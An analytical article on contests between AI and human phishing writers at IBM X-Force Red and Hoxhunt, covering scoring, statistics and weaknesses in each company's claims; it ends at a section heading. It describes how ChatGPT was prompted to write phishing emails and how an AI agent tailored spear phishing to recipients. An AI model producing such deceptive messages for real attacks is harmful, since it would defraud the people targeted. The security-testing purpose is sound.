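# Contests between AI and human phishers at IBM X-Force and Hoxhunt

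## How a phishing contest is run and scored

Phishing is sending deceptive messages to get people to click a link, open a file or give up information. Security companies send harmless versions to test employees, and since 2023 some have used these tests to compare human writers with AI. IBM reported in 2023 that an email by its own professionals had beaten one by ChatGPT. SecurityWeek's *The $64k Question* gives the click rates as 14% and 11%. Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, also found humans ahead that year, by 4.2% to 2.9%. By March 2025, Hoxhunt's AI was ahead. *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) gives 2.78% for the AI and 2.25% for the company's human team.

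The human side in IBM's test was X-Force Red, a team of more than 200 hackers. According to IBM's *X-Force Red offensive security services*, they are hired to break into clients' organisations and find the weak points. A team that attacks an organisation with its permission is called a red team. IBM's services include phishing a client's staff. Hoxhunt's main business is training its customers' employees by sending them simulated phishing emails as part of their normal work, and it also has a red team. The opponent in 2023 was ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, which is an AI system trained to produce text. In 2025 it was an AI agent, a language model set up to carry out a task over several steps, in this case with some data about each target. Hoxhunt offers that agent to its customers, so it was judging a contest in which its own product took part.

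### From recipient list to click count

A phishing simulation is a harmless phishing email that an organisation sends its own staff to see how they respond. A contest is a simulation that compares at least two emails.

The organiser first decides who will receive the phishing emails. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight months of simulations at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. They removed service mailboxes, people who were not active full-time staff, and anyone who had not logged in to the email system during the study, which left 19,789 employees. Unused accounts produce no clicks, so including them in a contest lowers the click rates for both the AI and human emails and narrows the gap between the two rates.

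The two sides then write their emails. Each email relies on a lure, a story meant to make the recipient act, for example that a parcel is waiting or a password is about to expire. The organiser decides how much time each side gets, whether both must use the same lure, and whether the writers may use open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is research on the target using publicly available information. With enough research, the writers can produce spear phishing, which is email tailored to a particular person or organisation. If only one side may do research, the contest is partly a test of that research.

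Next, participants should be randomly assigned to receive different emails. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a 15-month experiment at a company with more than 56,000 employees, in which 14,733 participants were randomly split into 12 groups of almost equal size. Employees who worked mostly in one specialised program, such as shop staff using a till system, clicked more than the others. If one email had gone to the shops and another to head office, the difference in clicks would have reflected the jobs as well as the emails. Random assignment spreads such differences evenly across the groups, apart from chance variation.

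An employee who spots one of the two phishing emails may warn a neighbour who has just received the other, which then gets fewer clicks than it otherwise would. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a year-long study with more than 13,000 simulated emails, randomly divided its participants into 30 groups, partly to make such warnings less likely.

Finally, the organiser sends the emails and the software records the responses. Hoxhunt sorts these into three outcomes: the recipient reports the email as suspicious, does nothing, or clicks the link. The click rate, which Hoxhunt calls the failure rate, is the share of recipients who click, and the report rate is the share who report. The two can overlap because some people click, then think again and report. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026), a study of 192,840 simulated emails to the staff of a large university,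 therefore counted clicks and reports separately. It found a click rate of 12.47% and a report rate of 5.62%. In the campaigns that tracked opening, recipients opened only about 35% of the emails, so many of those who did nothing had probably not opened the email, rather than read it and resisted.

Some clicks come from software. At UC San Diego Health, a wrong setting let Microsoft's email system automatically visit links in some of the simulated messages, so Ho and colleagues had to discard every click from a Microsoft address.

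### What a click leaves out

To test employees, an organiser must first get the emails to them, which usually means setting the email filter to let them through (allowlisting). At UC San Diego Health, allowlisting failed for one group of employees in each of two months, and the filter quarantined nearly all the simulated emails for those groups. Ho and colleagues reasonably excluded these groups for those months, since they were studying people. Click rates depend on delivery, and a criminal's email has to get past the filter. A contest with allowlisting doesn't test whether the AI's text or the human's would do that better.

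A phishing email that reaches the inbox may still carry a warning. Lain and colleagues put warnings above the simulated emails for two thirds of their participants. The lures were the same for everyone, but the third without warnings clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 times for the third with short warnings and 1,289 for the third with detailed ones. If the click rate is 10% at one company and 4% at another, the difference may therefore be due more to the email software than to the writers.

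After clicking, the victim usually still has to do something, such as type a password, run a document's macros (small programs inside it) or approve a payment, and the share of clicks that lead to such an action varies. In the study by Lain and colleagues, employees clicked on 5.67% of the emails and took a dangerous action on 4.14%, so about 73% of clicks led further. The company did not check whether the passwords were real, and some employees may have typed fake ones on purpose. The drop appears larger in the university logs, for which Hydari and colleagues give a rate of 12.47% for clicking and 2.99% for submitting credentials. The second figure covers only the campaigns that recorded submissions, so the two are not strictly comparable.

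Payments are even harder to test. The company that worked with Lain and colleagues tried a simulated "CEO fraud", in which the attacker poses as the boss, but cancelled it because it confused staff too much.

Reports matter because they help a company stop a phishing campaign before more employees fall for it. Google's *On Fire Drills and Phishing Tests* (2024) notes that a single report can be enough for a company to start a full response, and Lain and colleagues concluded that employees' reports could expose a new campaign within minutes of its launch. Ranking a contest's entrants by click rate alone ignores this, since an email that draws many clicks but is reported instantly could do less damage than one that draws fewer clicks and is reported later.

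A click rate describes the response to one email at one moment, not the share of employees who can be fooled. At UC San Diego Health, 9.7% of employees clicked in the first month, but after eight months 56% had clicked at least once. Few of them clicked habitually. It seems that most people will fall for some email on some day, so it is important to know what was in the email.

### The lure and its author

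For *Got Phished?* (2017), Goel, Williams and Dincelli sent harmless phishing emails, in eight versions, to 7,225 undergraduates. Some versions played on the fear of losing something, such as a course registration or tuition assistance, and others on the hope of gaining something, such as an iPad or a gift card. According to a table by Hydari and colleagues, the average click rate was 13.3%, but the version that threatened the loss of a course registration reached 37.3%. If the eight groups were of equal size, the other seven versions averaged about 10%.

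All these emails came from one research project and differed mainly in their story and how well it suited the reader. A message warning that the reader may lose a place on a course gives a student a reason to click at once, but not a hospital nurse.

The hospital data show a similar spread among employees. Ho and colleagues compared ten emails, each of which went to thousands of people:

| Lure | Click rate |
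|---|---:|
| Change to vacation policy | 30.8% |
| Change to the dress code | 27.7% |
| Traffic or parking violation | 18.6% |
| New building evacuation rules | 10.3% |
| DocuSign document | 9.6% |
| Medical document on OneDrive | 9.2% |
| Shared Microsoft document | 9.0% |
| Open enrolment for benefits | 7.6% |
| Problem with a login account | 1.9% |
| Problem with an Outlook password | 1.8% |

The best lure drew about 17 times as many clicks per recipient as the worst. Lures about open enrolment and vacation policy both concerned employee benefits, but one drew four times the click rate of the other. The training the study was designed to evaluate lowered click rates by 1.7 percentage points on average, a small effect compared with these differences. Two members of the team, Dameff and Mirian (2025), told a hacker conference in *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*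 that whoever controls the lures controls the failure rate.

Choosing the lure is part of a phisher's skill, so a difference between lures is partly a difference between writers. A professional who knows that staff care about their holidays deserves credit for using the fact. But that kind of skill would show up over many emails, and in any single email it is mixed with luck. The research offers no way to remove the luck, since the same appeal can make a writer look talented or clumsy depending on who receives it. In the studies that Hydari and colleagues summarise, an appeal to authority made students at one American university less likely to comply but made employees of a large British public body more likely to click.

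A contest with one email per side compares two emails rather than two kinds of author, even with thousands of recipients, because extra recipients only make the measurement of those two emails more precise. To compare authors, the organiser needs several emails from each. Giving both sides the same lure also helps, but the contest then measures how well each side words an idea, not who has the better ideas. IBM used one email per side, and Hoxhunt's 2023 contest used four.

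### Points, percentages and chance

The gap between two click rates can be stated in percentage points or as a percentage of the lower rate. In IBM's test, 14% is 3 percentage points above 11%, or 27% higher, because 3 is 27% of 11.

Relative differences look large when click rates are low. Hoxhunt's AI won in March 2025 by 0.53 percentage points, or about 24% in relative terms, which is close to IBM's 27%. Per 10,000 recipients, though, the winning side's lead would be 300 clicks at IBM's rates and 53 at Hoxhunt's. The relative difference also depends on which side is used as the base. In Hoxhunt's 2023 contest, the gap of 1.3 points means that the humans drew 45% more clicks than ChatGPT, or that ChatGPT drew 31% fewer than the humans. Hoxhunt's article on the contest gives the humans' lead as 45% in one place and 69% in another. The 69% appears to be a mistake, since it is ChatGPT's rate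 (2.9%) as a share of the humans' rate (4.2%).

Then there is chance. If an organiser repeated a contest with the same two emails and a fresh draw of recipients, the click rates would come out slightly different. The standard error measures the typical size of this wobble. For the difference between two click rates it is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the click rates, written as fractions, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of recipients. About 95% of the time, the observed difference will lie within 1.96 standard errors of the true one.

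In an invented case, one email draws clicks from 12% of 1,000 people and another from 10% of a different 1,000. The variance of the first click rate is 0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000, or 0.0001056, and that of the second is 0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000, or 0.00009. They add up to 0.0001956, and the square root of that sum is the standard error of the difference, 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 2.7 points. The first email leads by 2 points, plus or minus 2.7, so the data are consistent with anything from a lead of 4.7 points to a deficit of 0.7 and don't establish a winner.

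Halving the margin of error takes four times as many recipients. Ho and colleagues calculated before their comparison that they needed 2,095 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points. By the same kind of calculation, detecting a true difference between 12% and 10% would take a little over 5,000 people per group.

The formula assumes that recipients act independently, which is wrong when colleagues warn each other. Its larger weakness is that it ignores how much click rates vary from lure to lure, and adding recipients does not reduce that variation. The ten click rates from UC San Diego Health have a standard deviation of about 10 points. If each side in a contest drew one lure at random from a pool like that, chance alone would typically produce a gap of around 14 points, ten times the standard error in the invented case. With four lures a side, the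 gap would still be about 7 points. These figures are probably too high for a real contest, because the hospital's lures covered very different subjects and two writers with the same brief would produce more similar emails. The spread in points should also be smaller where click rates are as low as Hoxhunt's.

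## IBM's 2023 test of ChatGPT against its own red team

IBM published its result on 24 October 2023. Stephanie Carruthers, who led the test, was X-Force Red's "chief people hacker" and had spent nearly ten years writing phishing emails for clients. About 800 employees of a global healthcare company received ChatGPT's email, and about 800 others received one from Carruthers' team. The company is based in Canada, according to the technology news site TechRepublic.

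Three organisations had agreed to take part, but two withdrew because they feared too many of their staff would fall for the emails. IBM says the two had reviewed both emails, while Axios' *ChatGPT-written phishing emails are already scary good* mentions only ChatGPT's. The withdrawals weakened the test considerably. The human team writes for one organisation at a time, so with three organisations the test would probably have compared three pairs of emails instead of one. The company that stayed may also be unusual, since it was apparently less worried about how its employees would do than the two that withdrew.

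### How each side wrote its email

Carruthers gave ChatGPT five prompts, asking first what people in the healthcare industry care about, then how the email should persuade and who should appear to have sent it, and finally for the finished text. ChatGPT's list of concerns included career advancement and job stability, which would apply to almost any industry, and its email was about career advancement.

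The human team began by searching the company's blog, LinkedIn and Glassdoor, a site where employees review their employers. It found a recently launched wellness programme, favourable comments about it from staff, and the name of the person in charge. The team built a short survey around the programme. IBM says surveys are usually risky lures because people ignore them or find them suspicious, but the team judged that a real and popular programme made the risk worthwhile.

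Carruthers told SecurityWeek that she spent hours developing the ChatGPT prompts and that the first ones were "garbage". When the text sounded cold, she tried to make it warmer, but it became even colder or "really wacky". The 11% click rate therefore shows what a professional could achieve with ChatGPT in 2023, and a beginner might have done worse. Axios likewise expected ChatGPT to speed up experienced hackers rather than give new skills to inexperienced ones, who would lack the background to write workable prompts.

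According to VentureBeat, the human team began its email after ChatGPT had finished, and Carruthers was "very worried about who would win" from what she had seen of ChatGPT's work. Her team ran the contest, operated the AI and wrote the human entry, so it had a motive to try harder than it would on an ordinary job. Outsiders can't tell whether it did. An independent organiser could have collected both emails before either side saw the other's.

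### Clicks and reports

| Outcome | Human email | ChatGPT email | Gap | 95% margin of error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clicked | 14% | 11% | 3 points | ±3.2 points |
| Reported | 52% | 59% | 7 points | ±4.9 points |

The rates are SecurityWeek's. VentureBeat gives 51% for reports of the human email, which would widen that gap to 8 points.

The margins come from the standard error formula, with 800 recipients per email. For clicks, the two variances are 0.14 × 0.86 / 800, or 0.000151, and 0.11 × 0.89 / 800, or 0.000122. The square root of their sum is 0.0165, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 3.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval around the 3-point gap therefore runs from a human lead of 6.2 points to a ChatGPT lead of 0.2. If the two emails had been equally effective, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 7% of the time, so the difference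 is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Based on the published percentages, the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They correspond to about 112 clicks for the human email and 88 for ChatGPT's, a difference of 24, when 26 would have been just enough. But 113 and 87 clicks also round to 14% and 11%, so the published figures don't establish whether the result was significant. IBM would have needed about 2,550 recipients per email, roughly three times as many as it had, for a 90% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points at these rates. SiliconANGLE's *Study finds humans beat ChatGPT when creating phishing attacks* (2023) had reported in March that humans also won Hoxhunt's larger contest that year, which gives IBM's result some support.

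Employees found ChatGPT's email more suspicious, and the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence that they clicked on it less. Even the low end of the range for the gap in reports is 2 points. In practice the difference would hardly have helped the company, because it had more than 400 reports of each email and might have needed only one.

These margins come from just two emails, a wellness survey and a message about careers. A 3-point gap could easily have arisen even if one person had written both, since lures on similar subjects differed by far more than that at UC San Diego Health.

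TechRepublic reports that the average click rate for phishing emails at this company was 8%, and that X-Force Red sees an average of 18%. ChatGPT's email beat the company's average by more than its own margin of error, about 2.2 points. The human email also beat that average but fell short of X-Force Red's. According to TechRepublic, the company's average is likely low because it sends its staff simulated phishing emails every month, using standard templates. Regular practice would also fit the high report rates, which were around ten times the 5.62% that Hydari and colleagues found at a university. These comparisons are less reliable than the one between the two contest emails, because the other emails went out at other times with other lures. Still, they suggest that ChatGPT in 2023 could already do better than a stock template, even with employees who had plenty of practice.

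### What the human team knew

IBM gave three reasons for the human win: emotional intelligence, personalisation and a shorter subject line.

On emotional intelligence, IBM wrote that humans understand emotions in ways that AI "can only dream of". Its example was that the humans chose a real programme inside the company, while ChatGPT chose a broad topic. This difference mainly reflects what each side knew, since the humans had read about the programme and IBM describes no prompt that told ChatGPT about it. Recognising that a popular wellness programme would make a good lure may well take emotional intelligence, but ChatGPT had no chance in this test to show whether it could do the same.

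IBM's examples of personalisation have the same problem. One is the recipient's name in the greeting, which any mailing software can insert. The other is a reference to a real organisation, which came from the research.

The subject line is a better candidate, because its length has little to do with research. The human team's had three words and ChatGPT's had eight, and IBM suggests that the longer one made people suspicious before they opened the email. This is plausible, but IBM published no open rates, which would have helped to check it. An editor could also have shortened ChatGPT's line in seconds, so the difference in length is weak support for a general claim about human and AI writers.

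Only the humans used research about the company, so the test cannot separate the effect of the author from the effect of the research. IBM could have studied both with the same 1,600 employees by having ChatGPT and the humans each write one email with the research and one without it, then sending each email to 400 people. Comparing the authors would still have involved 800 people per group, as would comparing the emails with and without research. IBM would have needed more employees to learn whether research helps ChatGPT as much as it helps people.

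IBM's test was a reasonable comparison of two ways of working, because professionals normally research their targets and someone using a chatbot to save time may well not. It found that the quick, generic method came close to the slow, researched one. It doesn't show that people write more persuasively than ChatGPT when both have the same facts. Carruthers told TechRepublic that her team had not tested using AI to help with research. In a later experiment, AI researched its own targets. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports a 54% click rate for both the AI's emails and those written by human experts.

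### Sixteen hours against five minutes

ChatGPT wrote its email in five minutes, while Carruthers' team generally takes about 16 hours to write one.

The two figures cover different work. The 16 hours is the team's usual time for a phishing email, not a measurement of this one. It includes research on the target, which accounts for much of the time, according to Kosinski and Carruthers in a later IBM article, *With generative AI, social engineering gets more dangerous*. The five minutes includes no research on the company and leaves out the hours Carruthers spent developing the prompts. A fairer comparison would count only the writing. If research took 12 of the 16 hours, which is only a guess, the writing took four hours and the ratio falls to 48 to 1.

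Developing the prompts is a one-off cost, however, so it matters less each time someone reuses them. Carruthers said only that it took "hours". Assuming eight, the time per email works out as follows:

| Emails from the same prompts | Time per email, including a share of the prompt work | Speed relative to 16 hours |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 8 hours 5 minutes | 2 times |
| 10 | 53 minutes | 18 times |
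| 100 | 10 minutes | 98 times |
| 1,000 | 5.5 minutes | 175 times |

Most of the advantage therefore disappears for a single email, but it is large again after a hundred. The human team can't reuse its research in the same way, because one company's wellness programme is no use as a lure at another. It can, however, send the same email to everyone at the first company. The time saved therefore matters most to an attacker who wants to reach many organisations, while someone targeting one company might gladly spend two days on a better email.

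Dividing clicks by hours of work combines the two results. The human email drew about 112 clicks for 16 hours of work, or 7 an hour. ChatGPT's drew 88 for five minutes of work, or 1,056 an hour, about 150 times the human rate. Adding eight hours of prompt work lowers ChatGPT's rate to 10.9 an hour, about 1.6 times the human rate. If the prompts had taken more than about 12.5 hours, the humans would have had the higher rate on this first email.

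If the same prompts produced ten emails, and each went to 800 people and drew clicks from 11% of them, the rate would be about 100 clicks an hour, or 14 times the human rate. This assumes that the prompts would work equally well at ten companies, and IBM tried them at only one. Clicks per hour is also a crude measure of an attacker's success, because an attacker may need only one employee's password. The human email's 112 clicks are hardly better for that purpose than the AI email's 88, since both are far more than enough.

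IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* repeats the comparison without these qualifications, stating that generative AI cut the time needed to write a convincing phishing email from 16 hours to five minutes. It then says that its own survey "shows the impact", because 16% of the breaches it studied involved attackers using AI. But that percentage doesn't measure how long the attackers took or how they would have worked without AI. A prepared expert can get a usable email in five minutes, which is a real saving, but those five minutes don't cover everything the team does in 16 hours.

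### How Carruthers' view changed

Before the test, Carruthers would have said humans would win "hands down". Working on the prompts made her nervous. Although her team won, she told Axios the result made her "kind of fearful for the future". She wondered what the technology would be like in five years, then shortened that to six months.

She was less sure that criminals would hurry to use it. IBM had not seen them use generative AI widely in their campaigns, and she told TechRepublic that attackers were already highly effective without it, so they had little reason to spend more time and money on phishing. Her two opinions are compatible, since AI could become very good at phishing well before most phishers felt any need for it.

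For some time she continued to believe that skilled humans had an advantage. In an undated interview for SecurityWeek's *Hacker Conversations*, she doubted that AI could replace an expert spear phisher, because it lacked emotional intelligence. She made much the same point in mid-2024 to Perry Carpenter, a cybersecurity author and podcast host. About a month later, at the hacker conference DEF CON, she and her husband J.C. competed against an AI system that Carpenter had helped build. The contest was in voice phishing (vishing), or tricking people over the phone.

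Kosinski, in *Scam (increasingly) likely*, quotes Carruthers as saying that she went into the contest "really cocky" and that her reaction to the AI's first calls was "Oh no". According to Carpenter (2024), in *Let's talk Social Engineering*, each side had 22 minutes. The AI achieved 17 objectives, such as getting a particular piece of information, and the humans achieved 12. The AI scored about 1,450 points, but the humans won by 50 because their objectives were worth more. One short contest can't establish which side is better at vishing, and the couple on the human side may have been rusty. McKay (2024), in *DEF CON’s ‘vishing’ competition shows off social engineering tricks*, notes that they had not competed at DEF CON for almost 11 years. Still, Carruthers came away expecting AI to overtake humans eventually.

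Her article with Kosinski describes 2022, when ChatGPT was new and people asked whether it would take her job. She had thought it could not until AI could understand a person and build a campaign around them. About two and a half years later she said, "We've reached the point where I am concerned." According to the article, many models can now search the web, and AI agents can act on what they find. She said a few prompts could now produce a phishing message meant just for her. She changed her mind because AI could now research a target, which only her own team had done in 2023.

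## Hoxhunt's contests from 2023 to 2025

Hoxhunt ran its first contest in March 2023, seven months before IBM published its result. The two sides competed on more equal terms than in IBM's contest. Human writers and ChatGPT each had one afternoon to write a phishing email from the same prompt. Hoxhunt sent four pairs of these emails to 53,127 users of its training platform in over 100 countries. The human emails drew clicks from 4.2% of recipients and ChatGPT's from 2.9%.

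### One prompt for both sides

The emails were simple text with little branding because ChatGPT couldn't yet imitate logos or build a fake login page, so the humans gave up tools they would normally use. Hoxhunt also describes no research on the recipients by either side, so the humans had nothing like the wellness programme that IBM's team found. ChatGPT was at a disadvantage too, because Hoxhunt admitted that it was still learning how to write good prompts, and it ran the test before the release of GPT-4, a stronger model.

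If half the users received a human email and half received one of ChatGPT's, the 95% margin of error around the 1.3-point gap is 0.3 points, so the luck of who received which email doesn't explain the human win. The small number of emails is a bigger weakness. Even if the humans won all four pairs, that would happen by chance one time in 16 if the two sides were equally good. The shared prompts help, since both emails in a pair started from the same idea.

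Click rates ranged from over 14% among less trained users to between 2% and 4% among experienced users. Human phishers had their largest lead over ChatGPT in Sweden, and ChatGPT did best against users in the United States.

### The Joker

For its later rounds, Hoxhunt built an AI agent called JKR, short for Joker, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Now Outsmarts Humans in Spear Phishing, Analysis Shows*. In one task, JKR used details about the recipient, such as role and country, to write a new email designed to make that person click. In the other, it tried to make a human-written email more targeted and effective. Hoxhunt kept refining the model and prompts between rounds, and monitored the output to keep the emails within ethical limits.

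Hoxhunt sent 70,000 of JKR's emails in November 2024 and another 70,000 in March 2025. The last column of the table shows the AI's click rate as a percentage of the human phishers' rate.

| Round | AI click rate | Human click rate | AI's lead | AI rate as % of human rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| March 2023 (ChatGPT) | 2.9% | 4.2% | −1.3 points | 69% |
| November 2024 (JKR) | 2.1% | 2.3% | −0.2 points | 91% |
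| March 2025 (JKR) | 2.78% | 2.25% | +0.53 points | 124% |

In November 2024, JKR was better than the humans at fooling new users, but the human emails worked much better on people with more than six months of training. By March 2025, JKR did at least as well as the humans at every level of experience.

### Recalculating the headlines

Hoxhunt put JKR's lead over the human phishers in March 2025 at 24%. At the underlying click rates, a company with 1,000 employees could expect about 28 clicks on JKR's emails and 23 on the human ones, and either number would be enough for an attacker.

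Other choices in designing a phishing message can matter far more than whether an AI or a human writes it. *Phishing Trends Report* (Baker and Cartier, 2026), Hoxhunt's annual survey of its own data, describes simulated phishing that arrived as calendar invitations. Click rates reached 24% and were four to six times the company's usual level.

Hoxhunt's other headline was that AI had improved by 55% relative to human red teams since 2023. That figure is the sum of two gaps: the AI was 31% behind in 2023 and 24% ahead in 2025. Adding them gives the change in percentage points, from 69% of the human rate to 124%. As a proportion, the increase is

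(2.78 / 2.25) / (2.9 / 4.2) = 1.236 / 0.690 = 1.79

or about 79%. The headline therefore understates how much the ratio changed. In the same table, Hoxhunt gives the humans' decline relative to AI as 142%, using another method. The humans went from 44.8% ahead to 19% behind, a swing of 63.8 points, and 63.8 is 142% of 44.8. Calculated in the same way as the 79%, the human decline is 44%.

Some press coverage made the figure more misleading. SecurityWeek reported that AI had improved spear phishing effectiveness by 55%, but omitted that this was relative to humans. The AI emails of March 2025 were slightly less effective at getting clicks than those of March 2023.

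### Which side moved

From 2023 to 2025, the AI's click rate fell by 4%, from 2.9% to 2.78%, while the human phishers' rate fell by 46%, from 4.2% to 2.25%. The AI's relative gain came entirely from the fall in the human phishers' rate. The ratio of the AI's rate to theirs rose by 79%, and would have risen by 87% if the AI's rate had stayed at 2.9%.

Before November 2024, AI gained on the humans mostly because the human rate fell, but it then overtook them because its own rate rose. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the rate for the AI, JKR, rose by about a third, from 2.1% to 2.78%, while the human rate barely moved from 2.3%. If JKR had stayed at 2.1%, the humans would still have been ahead in March, whereas JKR would have overtaken them even if their rate had stayed at 2.3%.

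Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* uses the same absolute rates and attributes the change in the human rate to a change in the recipients. On this reading, people became almost twice as good at detecting human-written phishing in two years. They also became better at detecting AI-written phishing, since even JKR's rate was below the 2.9% that AI reached in 2023.

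That may be right, but a lower click rate on the human-written emails has other possible causes. Those emails could have been weaker or more familiar to the recipients. The later rounds could also have included more people with long training, which would lower the average even if nobody had learned anything new.

Hoxhunt had already warned against reading much into the absolute rates. It had switched from ChatGPT prompts to an agent, so the 2023 rates were not directly comparable with those from 2025, and it considered the comparison between AI and humans within each round more informative. This is reasonable because if users get better at spotting every kind of phishing, both rates fall but the ratio between them stays the same.

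But the argument only works if the human emails were equally good in every round, and Hoxhunt gives no evidence that they were. The change of method also weakens the trend Hoxhunt drew across its three rounds. In 2023 both sides worked from one prompt. In the later rounds JKR had details about each recipient, and some of its emails began as human ones. The AI's move from 31% behind to 10% behind therefore reflects the change of method as well as a better AI. Only the last two rounds had a similar design, and two points can't establish a trend, especially when the company kept testing and announced the first round that AI won.

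### Gaps in the published method

Hoxhunt doesn't report how many human emails it sent in the last two rounds. This hardly matters to the statistics for March 2025, because with 70,000 AI emails, about 3,200 human ones would have been enough for the 0.53-point gap to be statistically significant. The 0.2-point gap in November 2024 would have needed about 30,000 human emails, so that round may have been a tie.

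The number of different human emails is more important. If JKR wrote a separate email for most recipients, its click rate is an average over thousands of lures, so no single lure affects it much. This is an improvement on 2023, when each side had four emails. But the human click rate could still depend on a handful of lures.

Hoxhunt also doesn't report whether the human emails were personalised. They can't have been personalised to the same degree on the same scale, because at ten minutes each, 70,000 emails would take one person almost six years of full-time work. JKR may therefore have led because its emails were adapted to the reader, not because AI writes better than a professional who has the same details. Still, being able to adapt every email is a large part of AI's appeal to attackers. In Security Boulevard's *In a Social Engineering Showdown* (2025), Casey Ellis, the founder of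 the security company Bugcrowd, similarly expects AI agents to do better when the goal is breadth rather than depth, because they can work at scale and without sleep.

The origin of the human emails is also unclear. Hoxhunt says JKR generated attacks "instead of using traditional attack libraries", which suggests that the human emails may have been Hoxhunt's existing training emails. If so, the comparison favoured JKR more than the phrase "elite human red teams" implies. JKR's instructions were to get as many clicks as possible, whereas a training library needs easy emails as well as hard ones. Some recipients might also have seen the library's emails before. Hoxhunt's *Fight AI with AI* argues that employees learn to recognise a test when a programme reuses a small set of templates.

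Hoxhunt doesn't say that it randomly assigned users to AI or human emails. Its normal training is deliberately not random. According to Hoxhunt's *The Wall Street Journal Got It Wrong*, people who click get easier simulations afterwards, and people who are good at reporting phishing get harder ones.

A small imbalance in experience between the two groups of users could produce JKR's lead. Suppose less trained users click on 14% of emails and experienced users on 3%, roughly the rates of 2023. If the share of less trained users is five percentage points higher in one group, that group's overall click rate will be 0.55 points higher, slightly more than the gap in March 2025. Hoxhunt's finding that JKR did at least as well at every level of experience counts against this explanation, though users at the same level can differ in job, country and employer.

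Finally, Hoxhunt combines JKR's two tasks in one click rate. When a human email that JKR improved drew more clicks, part of the credit belongs to the person who wrote the original. Separate results would have shown how well the AI did by itself. They could also have allowed the cleanest comparison in the project, between each improved email and its original. Both would have had the same basic lure, so any difference in clicks would have come mostly from JKR's changes.

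Some of Hoxhunt's published numbers are hard to reconcile. Its 2025 report gives the user base for the 2023 study as over 2.5 million people, but the original article counted 53,127 recipients and put the platform's entire user base at 1.5 million. The larger figure probably describes the platform in 2025. The show notes for Hoxhunt's podcast *AI Phishing Attacks Now 24% More Effective Than Humans* attribute the 24% lead to "50,000+" simulations, although the report counts 70,000 AI emails in that round alone, perhaps because someone confused that round with the 2023 contest. These slips don't change the click rates, but outsiders have no data to check those either.

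### Recipients trained by the organiser

All recipients of these emails were Hoxhunt users, and the company has a commercial interest in how they responded. It sells JKR under the name Spear Phishing Agent, and its 2025 report ends by inviting customers to switch the agent on. It also sells the training it recommends as protection against AI phishing. A win for the agent therefore helps Hoxhunt advertise the product and the need for it.

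Hoxhunt has published reassuring results as well as alarming ones. In 2023 it told customers that fear of ChatGPT was overdone. But it recommended its kind of training then too, so either result suited that part of its business.

Hoxhunt's evidence for the training is that experienced users click less. Baker and Cartier give a typical click rate of 20% before a company adopts Hoxhunt and 3% after 12 months, although they note that the baseline figures come from separate data sets. Hoxhunt also reports that the click rate at one customer, the energy company AES, fell from 7.6% to 1.6%. Another customer, the Finnish telecom company Elisa, compared 1,000 Hoxhunt users with 2,000 people at 11 companies with traditional training, and the traditionally trained group was 20 times as likely to click.

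The 2025 study at UC San Diego Health found a much smaller benefit from training. Ho and colleagues randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group that saw only an error page after clicking. The trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower on average, a tenth of the 17-point drop that Baker and Cartier's figures imply. The benefit also depended on the lure. The click rate for an email about a supposed problem with a login account was 3.4% without training and about 1% with it. For the email about the change to the vacation policy, it was 31% without training and between 30% and 32% with it.

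Ho and colleagues tested training from companies other than Hoxhunt. Proofpoint supplied the lessons, which employees received only if they clicked, and KnowBe4 supplied the separate annual course. More than half of the lesson sessions ended within ten seconds. Hoxhunt accepts that training of this sort does little. It says its own lessons are different because they are interactive, take about 30 seconds and also go to people who report the email.

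Some evidence supports the view that design matters. In the hospital study, employees who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but Ho and colleagues caution that people who finish a lesson may be more careful to begin with. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, people who had clicked once were more likely to click the next time. Certain designs of the page that appeared after the click largely removed this effect, including one that explicitly urged people to report suspicious emails.

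Hydari and colleagues also found that most repeated clicking reflected lasting differences between employees rather than the effect of earlier clicks and lessons. This is a problem for Hoxhunt's comparison of new and experienced users, who may differ in more than their training. Experienced users may also have learned to recognise Hoxhunt's simulations in particular. The company concedes that none of its customer examples is a randomised trial. Its training may well work better than the hospital's, but Hoxhunt would need a trial like the hospital's to show that.

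The contest's result may not apply to people without this training. Osterman Research wanted to see the same experiment on employees with conventional training. In the November 2024 round, JKR was already ahead with the newest users, so AI might have overtaken the human team sooner in an ordinary workforce.

### A second win without figures

In a July 2026 update to *Fight AI with AI*, Hoxhunt stated that its agents had beaten elite red teams again in 2026 testing, and cited its 2026 trends report as the source. The web edition, by Baker and Cartier, draws on more than 50 million simulations and real attacks but gives no click rates for a contest between AI and humans. The key takeaways of Hoxhunt's *Phishing Trends Report 2026* (2026) don't include any either.

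The claim is plausible, since language models have improved a great deal since March 2025. By September 2026 the agent could also use open-source intelligence about the recipient as well as personal context, according to IT Business Net's *Hoxhunt Expands Adaptive Phishing Training Beyond Email* (2026). But without click rates, the number of emails or a description of the human side, nobody outside the company can tell whether the lead has grown. Osterman Research had said it most wanted to learn from another round whether the AI's click rate would be above or below 2.78%, but Hoxhunt has not published that figure.

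## Independent experiments and real attacks

Researchers who don't sell phishing training have also compared AI with human writers. A team based mainly at Harvard ran the two experiments most similar to Hoxhunt's contests. Human experts easily beat AI in the first, and the two tied in the second.

### From a clear human lead to a tie

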